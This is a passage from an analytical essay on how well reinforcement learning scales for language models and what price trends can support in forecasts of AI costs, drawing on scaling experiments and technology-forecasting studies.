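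Ord's advice on dividing compute is also more moderate than his headline figures suggest. In the discussion thread, he says companies should divide it among the kinds of scaling in proportion to how much a doubling of each improves capabilities, perhaps 3:1:2 for pre-training, RL and inference. RL would then take a quarter of training compute. By that rule, xAI's roughly equal split between pre-training and RL for Grok 4 already gave RL too much. But the rule assumes each kind of compute improves the same capabilities. One LessWrong commenter argued that RL could take most of the budget even if it scales worse, because it teaches specific skills that models can't pick up from ordinary text.

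*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection to the conclusion. It argues that even if companies stop increasing their spending, better algorithms and hardware will multiply what their compute can achieve by roughly ten every 1.6 years, at the rates Ord uses (3x and 1.4x a year). Ord's claim is narrower than the one this objection addresses, because by "compute scaling" he means adding more chips. He accepts that research could still improve the results. He expects the boost from scaling to be about half as important as it has been since 2020, with progress depending more on researchers' ideas.

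On Ord's figures, once RL compute matches pre-training compute, a GPT-sized jump through RL alone would need about 500,000x more total compute. At 4.2x a year (3 × 1.4), improvements in algorithms and hardware would take about nine years to provide that. If the RL curve were twice as steep, the jump would need about 500x, which would take a little over four years. Both estimates assume that RL algorithms improve as fast as the general estimate, which nobody has established. With either slope, further RL scaling now adds noticeably to total compute.

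## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning scaling

Both RL slopes in that calculation are uncertain, but an experiment could measure the slope directly if it met four conditions:

- Every run starts from the same base model, because a better one may score higher after the same RL.
- The recipe stays fixed, including the algorithm, the training problems and the limit on answer length.
- Compute varies over several orders of magnitude, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range.
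- The researchers forecast the result of a larger run from smaller ones, then carry out the larger run.

OpenAI's charts cover a wide enough range, but outsiders can't check the first two conditions and had no chance to test a forecast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public experiment that comes much closer. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on NVIDIA GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of their 53,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. The score is the average share of correct answers.

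### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped formula to these scores:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness).

The ceiling (A in the paper) is the score that the run would approach with unlimited RL compute. The midpoint (C_mid) is the amount of compute that produces half of the total gain. The steepness (B) determines how quickly the score rises as compute increases. At a steepness of 1, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16 times as much compute, while at a steepness of 2 it takes 4 times as much.

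The slope of this curve varies, unlike that of the straight line in Ord's estimate. At the midpoint, the slope is proportional to the steepness parameter multiplied by the total gain, so one recipe can look steeper than another just because it has a higher ceiling.

Early results can also hide a large difference in ceilings. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%. Recipe X has a ceiling of 60%, a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 80%, a steepness of 0.85 and a midpoint of 9,000 GPU-hours.

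| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.4% | 24.7% |
| 1,000 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| 16,000 | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| 100,000 | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 80% |

A researcher who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would see no difference between Recipe X and Recipe Y, but reaching 58% takes about 76,000 GPU-hours with Recipe X and about 17,000 with Recipe Y.

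For this reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't estimate ceilings. Most of its runs ended before the scores levelled off, so it fits a straight line to the early part of the curve. Researchers can also mistake a plateau for a ceiling, because a run can level off for other reasons. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model seemed to have stopped improving at 30% accuracy. When the researchers restarted it with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and trained it for another 2,000 steps, it reached 41%.

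### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with short runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid each choice separately in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

In the short runs, one of the largest improvements came from fixing a numerical problem. Some chips generate answers while others update the model, and the two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns the answers' scores into adjustments to the model, also raised the ceiling substantially.

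Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised the ceiling of ScaleRL itself:

| ScaleRL setting | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| 2,048 answers per update instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

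The longer limit on answers delayed the midpoint more than fourfold but led to a better model in the end. This fits Ord and Denain's shared view that RL improves performance largely through longer outputs. It also means a ceiling measured at one answer length doesn't apply at another.

Other choices, such as how the algorithm averages the results of different answers and whether it penalises long ones, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The two groups are not clearly separate. According to the paper's abstract, the order and selection of problems mainly affect speed, but in the short runs, dropping problems that the model had already mastered raised the ceiling. And when the researchers undid any single choice in the finished recipe, including the more precise arithmetic, the ceiling stayed within their two-point margin of error. Several of the improvements probably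 fix overlapping problems, so removing one has little effect when most of the others remain.

This matters for Denain's evidence that the slope can improve. For Epoch AI, he compared ScaleRL with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, and ScaleRL had more than twice the slope. However, the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more of its answers were cut off at the length limit. Part of the gap therefore comes from that instability. Switching the finished ScaleRL recipe back to the loss function from DAPO, a popular successor to GRPO, only reduced the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. A company that already had a stable recipe in 2024 would probably have gained much less than a doubling from the same improvements, but we don't know how good OpenAI's recipe was.

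### How well early results predicted later ones

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. A forecast for Llama 4 Scout, fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, also remained accurate through 45,000 GPU-hours.

These are good results, but the first test was easier than it sounds. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting score, and a prediction of no further improvement would have been nearly right. The test is evidence against extending the middle of the curve in a straight line, because doubling compute around the midpoint brought about 29% of the total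 gain and the last doubling brought only about 5%.

The S-shaped formula also gave more stable estimates of the ceiling than a power law, the usual formula for pre-training. The power law gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 74% when the data before 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. The S-shaped formula gave 64.5% both times. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the same formula for models that prove theorems and also finds that the estimated ceiling barely changes when some data are left out. It cautions, however, that nobody can observe the true ceiling.

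Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-shaped formula against a straight line. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After step 200, a run on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included 5,000 coding problems levelled off as the S-shaped formula predicted. Both runs used the same base model and algorithm, so a fairly small change in the training data was apparently enough to change which formula predicted better. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

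A third formula fits just as well on its own data. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, worked with the failure rate, the share of problems a model gets wrong:

log(failure rate) = constant − k × log(compute).

If k were 0.1, halving the failure rate would take about 1,000 times as much compute. This formula has no ceiling below 100%, yet it explains more than 99% of the variation in the results. A close fit is therefore weak evidence of what will happen beyond the data. The experiments support forecasts over roughly a doubling or tripling of compute, when the recipe is stable and the problems are like those in training. Ord's figure of 10,000x requires extending a curve much further.

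### Base models, budgets and tasks

The slope also depends on the model that RL starts from. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that k rises with size:

k = maximum ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N),

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half its maximum. Larger models learn faster, but each increase in size helps less than the one before. Using models of up to 32 billion parameters, they predicted how efficiently the 72-billion model would learn, and the prediction was close. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models. At small budgets the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one, because it could complete more training steps for the same compute.

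Shen and colleagues also varied the amount of pre-training. They pre-trained small models (5 million to 1 billion parameters) on records of chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. The slope of the RL curve rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The best share of the total training budget to use for RL also rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter chess model.

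This gives Denain a second argument. Even if RL methods had not improved since o1, better base models might have made the curve steeper. But Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of size shrinks as models grow, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on models as large as today's best.

How a developer spends the compute matters too. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided it into three parts:

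compute = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates.

They used about 120,000 hours on NVIDIA H200 chips to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With few attempts per problem, scores rose quickly and then levelled off. With more attempts, they rose more slowly but for longer. The best number of attempts grew with the budget until it reached a limit, and in one set of runs 512 attempts still did better than 2,048. (Khatri and colleagues saw little effect from changing the number of attempts, but they only compared values between 8 and 32 and kept the total number of answers per update fixed.)

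A single run with fixed settings can therefore level off at a point where a run planned for a larger budget would keep improving. If OpenAI took the points on its o1 chart from one long run, their slope may understate what the company could achieve by planning a larger run from the start.

Most of these studies train models on mathematics, and the gains don't reliably carry over to other subjects. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics barely improved coding or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Even within mathematics, some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the set-aside problems kept rising. These results support Ord's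 suspicion that benchmarks close to the training tasks overstate progress elsewhere.

Developers can respond by training on more kinds of tasks. When Khatri and colleagues combined mathematics and code, scores in each subject followed their own S-shaped curve. For agents, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that varied training data helped more than a larger model. Its fitted exponent for model size is 0.30, so doubling the parameters removes about 19% of the loss (its measure of error) that a larger model could remove. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and according to the paper, nobody has verified the trend at 70 billion or more.

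### Whether RL adds new abilities

The ceilings may exist because RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues made this argument in 2025, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but when k was large, their base models often caught up or overtook them.

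Later work supports at least part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found 29 school mathematics problems for which a model's single most likely answer was correct after RL but not before. With 64 random attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched RL's single-attempt results without further training by using a different way of drawing answers from base models.

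But RL can also extend what a model is able to solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with RL and tested it on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the same RL-trained model did better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 1,024. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments on hard puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that the model had almost never considered before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

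*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, RL added abilities only when pre-training had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily.

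Meeting those conditions seems hard in practice. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and RL-trained versions of those models solved only a modest share. Models trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did better. The paper suggests that the base models could have learned more but that RL failed to find the solutions they needed to learn from.

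RL can lower costs even when it doesn't enable a model to solve new problems. If it raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%, the model needs an average of 2 attempts instead of 100 to get a correct answer, which then costs a fiftieth as much if answers stay the same length. These savings stop growing once the model reliably solves everything it used to solve occasionally. Further progress then requires a better base model or training problems that lead it to new solutions.

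### How far the experiments are from frontier training

Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips for the RL training of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. That was 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, which implies that pre-training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. ScaleRL's longest run took the same number of GPU-hours as R1-Zero's RL training, on faster chips, although it trained a much smaller model. Measured in GPU-hours, public research has caught up with what a leading open developer was doing in early 2025.

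ScaleRL's longest run, at 100,000 GPU-hours, is much further behind the largest companies in compute. The 200,000 chips that xAI used to train Grok 4 could complete that many GPU-hours in half an hour. If all of them had run RL for 30 days, they would have used 1,440 times as many GPU-hours as ScaleRL's longest run. The length of xAI's RL run isn't public, and the newer chips in Khatri and colleagues' study would narrow the gap, but probably only to a factor of several hundred.

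Cheng, Huang and colleagues report that when Meta announced Muse Spark in April 2026, it described training scores that rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This is encouraging evidence that RL can still work predictably in a commercial model. But training scores can rise faster than scores on new problems, and the number of steps is a poor measure of compute if later steps involve longer answers.

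The slopes from small experiments can't replace the missing evidence. ScaleRL's standard run needed only about 4 times as much compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain, whereas Ord estimates that o1 would need about 10,000 times as much to raise its AIME score from 20% to 80%. This difference doesn't mean that ScaleRL is thousands of times more efficient, because the two results measure different things. Khatri and colleagues measured how a small model approached a ceiling of 61% on problems similar to its training data, while OpenAI tested a far larger model on a competition where its score could keep rising well above 61%.

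To measure the slope that matters for the dispute, a developer would need to start several RL runs from one frontier base model, with compute budgets at least ten times apart, and publish the scores at fixed answer lengths. Repeating the experiment with the developer's 2024 recipe would show whether Denain is right that the slope has improved.

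## What the data can support in forecasts of cost

Until a developer publishes such an experiment, forecasters have to rely mostly on price trends. In his reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Denain imagined a case in which the first AI system able to perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to do the job. If the fastest cost reductions continue, he wrote, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

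The price is invented, but the task is real. An Epoch AI writer used it to test how close AI was to taking over their own job. Denain's two years come from the top of his range of 5–10x a year, and other published rates give very different waits:

years to fall 100-fold = log(100) ÷ log(yearly factor).

| Yearly factor | Years from $50,000 to $500 | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 13x | 1.8 | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Epoch AI) |
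| 10x | 2.0 | Top of Denain's range |
| 5x | 2.9 | Bottom of Denain's range |
| 3x | 4.2 | Rough estimate for better algorithms alone |
| 1.7x | 9 | Average list price, adjusted for capability (Zhu) |

The 13x figure is a reasonable starting point for a buyer who will use any model that does the job, because Roodman and Emberson tracked the cheapest route to each score. The cost of a new capability may fall even faster. If the $50,000 job follows the pattern they found, with the fastest decline at the start, its cost will fall to $500 in about 16 months. But a buyer who has built a product around one model and can't replace it gets almost none of this decline. Existing models' list prices fell only about 7% a year in Zhu's data, and at that rate the same drop would take more than 60 years.

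The 1.7x rate is suitable for converting the whole market's spending into a quantity of AI, but it is little help in predicting when a particular job will become cheap.

Forecasts for a single hard task have the least evidence behind them. The closest evidence is probably the cost of fixing software bugs on SWE-bench Verified, which fell about 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval from 0.7x to 32x. At the central rate, a hundredfold drop in cost would take about three years. It would take 16 months at the fast end of the interval and would never happen at the slow end, where the cost rises. The cost of a single task also falls in steps, because it stays the same until a cheaper model can do the task.

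### Forecast error from a short series

Even a buyer who picks the right rate has to assume that it will continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They model the price of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log price this year = log price last year + average yearly change + random shock.

The shocks in this model are permanent. If a price war halves the price this year, next year's decline starts from the lower level. Studies of AI prices usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of price instead. That treats a shock as a temporary departure from the trend, so long-range forecasts look more certain than they are.

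For a random walk, the expected squared error of a forecast, in logs, is

K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m),

where K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly changes, m is the number of past changes in the data and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ inside the brackets is there because new shocks accumulate. The τ² ÷ m is there because the forecaster has only an estimate of the average change, and any error in it grows every year.

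The formula works only when m is greater than 3. Detailed AI price data begin in 2023, so they contain only about three yearly changes, too few to show how much the changes normally vary. Farmer and Lafond also give the full distribution of the errors, which can be used to calculate a range for shorter series. The table gives these ranges for a forecast two years ahead, assuming an estimated K of 0.5, which means that a typical yearly change differs from the trend by a factor of about 1.6.

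| Yearly changes in the data | 95% range around the forecast price |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 300,000x either way |
| 3 | 51x either way |
| 5 | 10x either way |
| 10 | 5.8x either way |
| 33 | 4.4x either way |

A forecast of $500 based on three yearly changes in cost has a range of about $10 to $25,000. With 33 yearly changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, the range is about $110 to $2,200.

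The K of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true value for AI could be higher. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster price declines also had more erratic ones. Their two fitted lines imply a K of about 1.0 or 2.0 for a technology that gets 13x cheaper each year. If K were known to be 1.0, a forecast based on three years of data would put the price of the $50,000 job between $8 and $10,600 after two years. These values of K come from extending the lines far beyond the technology with the fastest price decline in the sample, so they are a reason for caution but don't measure AI's volatility.

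Monthly prices provide more data points. Zhu's index has 18 monthly changes. The three largest falls were 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10 in logs, while the average fall was about 0.04. Even if the other 15 changes were identical, the standard deviation would be about 0.06 a month, and the 95% range for the following year would run from a 65% fall to a 4% rise. The real range should be wider, since the other months did vary. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to this window "supports no forecast of later ones".

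Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only five yearly changes. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because each year's change tended to resemble the previous year's. If AI prices behave similarly, the ranges above are too narrow. The test also slightly favored the method because the researchers had already dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their full histories, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known.

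### Why AI prices may not follow the formula

The formula assumes that the average rate of change and the size of the shocks stay the same. In AI, some causes of falling prices can work only once, such as a switch to more efficient batching or a cut in profit margins. Farmer and Lafond's histories contain several sudden changes of trend, so their observed errors include the effects of those changes. Three years of AI prices may not contain any such change, and if they don't, they can't be used to estimate how large one might be.

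AI prices also fall mainly when new models arrive. In the three months with the largest falls in Zhu's index, the models already on sale moved it by 0.2% at most. Nearly all the movement came from new models, including DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, GPT-4.1 nano in May and GPT-5 nano in September. Removing GPT-5 nano alone would have eliminated 43% of September's fall. A forecast for a particular date is therefore partly a forecast of whether some company will have released a cheap model by then. Splitting the data into months adds little information about that, because the index depends on a few releases.

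Saturated benchmarks, on which most good models score near the top, create a different problem. They can still show how cheaply models reach an old score, but not what harder work costs. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, whose short price history covers capabilities that have only just appeared. Measured prices fall fastest under those conditions, so a forecaster who always uses the newest benchmark will tend to predict declines that are too fast.

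Basing the forecast on production instead of time probably wouldn't improve it much. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, so rapid growth in AI use would bring rapid price falls. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches on past technologies and finds that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better. When one forecast was far off, the other was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

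### AI and other technologies

Other technologies give a forecaster some idea of what a sustained price decline looks like. These figures come from Farmer and Lafond's data, with yearly factors calculated from their log rates:

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly factor | Standard deviation of yearly changes (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 2.3x | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 1.8x | 0.32 |
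| Transistors | 38 | 1.6x | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 1.6x | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 1.1x | 0.15 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | Cost rose 14% a year | 0.22 |

Solar power is the usual example of a technology that became much cheaper. The inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. If the price of a fixed level of AI capability fell 13-fold a year, it would match that decline in about three years.

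The recent fall in the cost of AI seems exceptional, though it could be just a few good years. DNA sequencing prices varied so much that a year one standard deviation better than average would have brought a fall of about 5x. But a technology with the same average and volatility would be very unlikely to average 13x a year for three years, because that is more than three standard deviations from the expected result. We can't infer from this comparison that the decline will last, since none of the 66 technologies in the data averaged even 3x a year over its recorded history.

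Part of the gap also comes from measurement. Some of the older series, such as the one for televisions, ignore improvements in quality, which makes progress look slower. This explains much less of the gap for DNA sequencing and computer memory, where the unit has stayed roughly the same.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months. Zhu's data cover almost exactly the next 18 months. By his measure, the lowest price per token among models more capable than the January 2025 median fell only about 1.6x a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell about 2.3x a year, with estimates from 1.2x to 4.3x depending on how the analysis treats uncertainty about capability.

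Epoch's leading example supports the opposite conclusion. The cost of matching o3 on GPQA Diamond fell about 80x a year over nearly the same period, or about 28x a year excluding OpenAI's price cut at the end of July 2026.

Altman's 10x lies between these results, but that doesn't make it accurate. He didn't say which level of AI he meant, or whether "cost" meant the price of a token or of a finished task. Zhu's lowest prices don't account for how many tokens a model uses, and few models qualified at the start (14 above the median and 7 above the 75th percentile), so one cheap model could change the rate greatly. The o3 example includes token use, but it is one of the most dramatic cases Epoch could have chosen. A reader could use data from the same 18 months to argue that Altman's forecast was much too optimistic or much too cautious.

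Denain's February 2026 range of 5–10x is a little easier to check because he gave a FrontierMath example and said he meant the cost of reaching a given capability. Epoch's later figure of 13x is better understood as a revised estimate of the same trend than as evidence that he was too cautious. Most of the data behind it come from before he wrote, and he had promised a more rigorous analysis from Epoch.

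The evidence from after February 2026 is limited and mixed. Zhu's index of average prices was roughly flat from January to July. On the analog circuit questions in *Razavi-Bench*, the cost of scoring 80% fell 14x per year, while the cost of scoring 70% fell 2.8x per year, counting from December 2025. The first rate is above Denain's range and the second is below it, but the benchmark has only 50 questions.

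Farmer and Lafond cite expert forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, and they list vested interests among the reasons expert opinion can be biased. Altman's company benefits if customers expect AI to become cheap. That is a good reason to prefer forecasts that have a specific task, price and date, though it isn't evidence that he was wrong.

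### What falling prices don't show

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark costs would not show when the price decline in Denain's example starts. It starts when some AI can do the whole job, because until then there is no AI price for the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported tests of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although those two led its general capability index.

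The Epoch writer who tested AI on their own job also tested whether it could move an article from Google Docs to two websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas completed part of one transfer but handled the footnotes badly. The writer put the chance of an AI doing the whole task by the end of 2026, even very slowly, at 10%, and expected the chance to reach 50% by mid-2028. The date when the task first becomes possible is so uncertain that the two-month difference between the waits at 13x and 10x hardly matters, and a forecaster would learn more from evidence about that date.

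List prices are also weak evidence of what providers spend. Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%, which implies inference costs of $2.7 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of sales. According to the company's share prospectus, those costs were about 15 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. Posted prices for existing models barely moved over that period, so a forecaster estimating Anthropic's costs from them would have missed a fourfold fall relative to revenue.

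A company can earn a healthy margin on inference and still lose money. Projections from near the end of 2025 put Anthropic's total expenses for the year at about $9.7 billion, more than twice its revenue, with $4.1 billion of that going to training. A company in that position might keep prices high to pay for research, or cut them to win customers, whatever happens to the cost of serving a token.

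A company's AI bill can rise even as prices fall, because the bill is the unit price multiplied by the quantity used. A 13-fold price fall cuts a $1 million bill to about $77,000 if the workload stays the same, but if the company also runs 20 times as much work, the bill rises to about $1.5 million.

Spending in 2026 looks much more like the second case. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described computing costs as plummeting while total spending kept climbing, because usage was growing even faster. Other figures from the year agree:

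- You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in August. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI.
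- Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records.
- The largest data-centre companies made $156.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter, and the trend pointed to $770 billion for the year, according to Epoch AI.

These numbers measure different things, and adding them up would count some money twice. Customers' payments are the closest to a total bill for using AI. The compute figures include research and training, and much of the data-centre investment pays for capacity that companies will use in later years. Epoch projected in June that by the third quarter, five of these companies would be investing more than the cash their businesses generate, so investment can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely without outside money.

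The spending data don't establish that the pattern is a "Classic Jevons Paradox", as Axios called it. In a Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Lower prices would need to have caused the extra use, but AI also became much more capable over the same period, and customers might have bought a lot more of it even at constant prices.

Revenue growth also doesn't show how much more AI people used. If OpenAI's revenue tripled, its customers bought about 5 times as much AI assuming quality-adjusted prices fell 1.7x, or 39 times as much assuming they fell 13x.

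### Cost forecasts under steep and shallow RL curves

The returns to RL affect a forecast first by changing the price of a job when AI becomes able to do it. Suppose today's best model could do Denain's job only by reasoning at great length, for $50,000. A developer then trains a new model with more RL, and it does the job with fewer tokens at the same price per token.

If RL improves scores as fast as inference does, 10x more RL can replace a 10x increase in inference tokens. On the RL curve that Ord read from OpenAI's o1 chart, which is half as steep, 10x more RL replaces only about a 3.2x increase.

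| Increase in RL | Job cost on the steep curve | Job cost on the shallow curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10x | $5,000 | about $16,000 |
| 100x | $500 | $5,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of the extra training, which a large provider can spread over many users. It stops at 100x because Ord thought in February 2026 that developers could afford roughly that much more RL.

After a 100x increase, the shallow curve leaves the job ten times as expensive. Making up that difference would take one year if prices then fell 10x a year, about 17 months at 5x, and four and a half years at 1.7x. Ord's pessimistic reading of RL and Denain's optimistic reading of prices together imply a delay of about a year in this example for a buyer who can switch models freely, but a buyer who needs the job done at launch would still pay ten times as much.

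The slope could also affect the rate of decline. Newer models reach an old score with fewer tokens partly because they have had more RL, so the 13x probably already includes some of RL's benefits. Multiplying a 13x yearly decline by a saving from future RL would count some of the same progress twice. Suppose RL compute had been growing 10x a year on the shallow curve, and the cheapest models had gained the full 3.2x saving. Everything else would then account for about 4x of the 13x. If RL compute stopped growing, costs would fall 4x a year, and Denain's job would take 3.3 years to reach $500 instead of 1.8.

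Some of the possible savings don't depend on RL. Denain notes that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps seems to be improving exponentially, which could let them solve some problems with far fewer tokens. He doesn't think RL is driving this trend, and the improvement may require larger models, which cost more per token. He also points out that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. A fall in token use can therefore come from more RL, a better base model or training aimed at shorter answers.

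Price records can't show which RL curve is right, because outsiders can count the tokens a new model saves but can't tell how much of the saving came from RL. Neither the o1 chart nor the public experiments establish the slope for today's frontier models, so a forecaster who needs a number for 2027 should run the calculation with both slopes.
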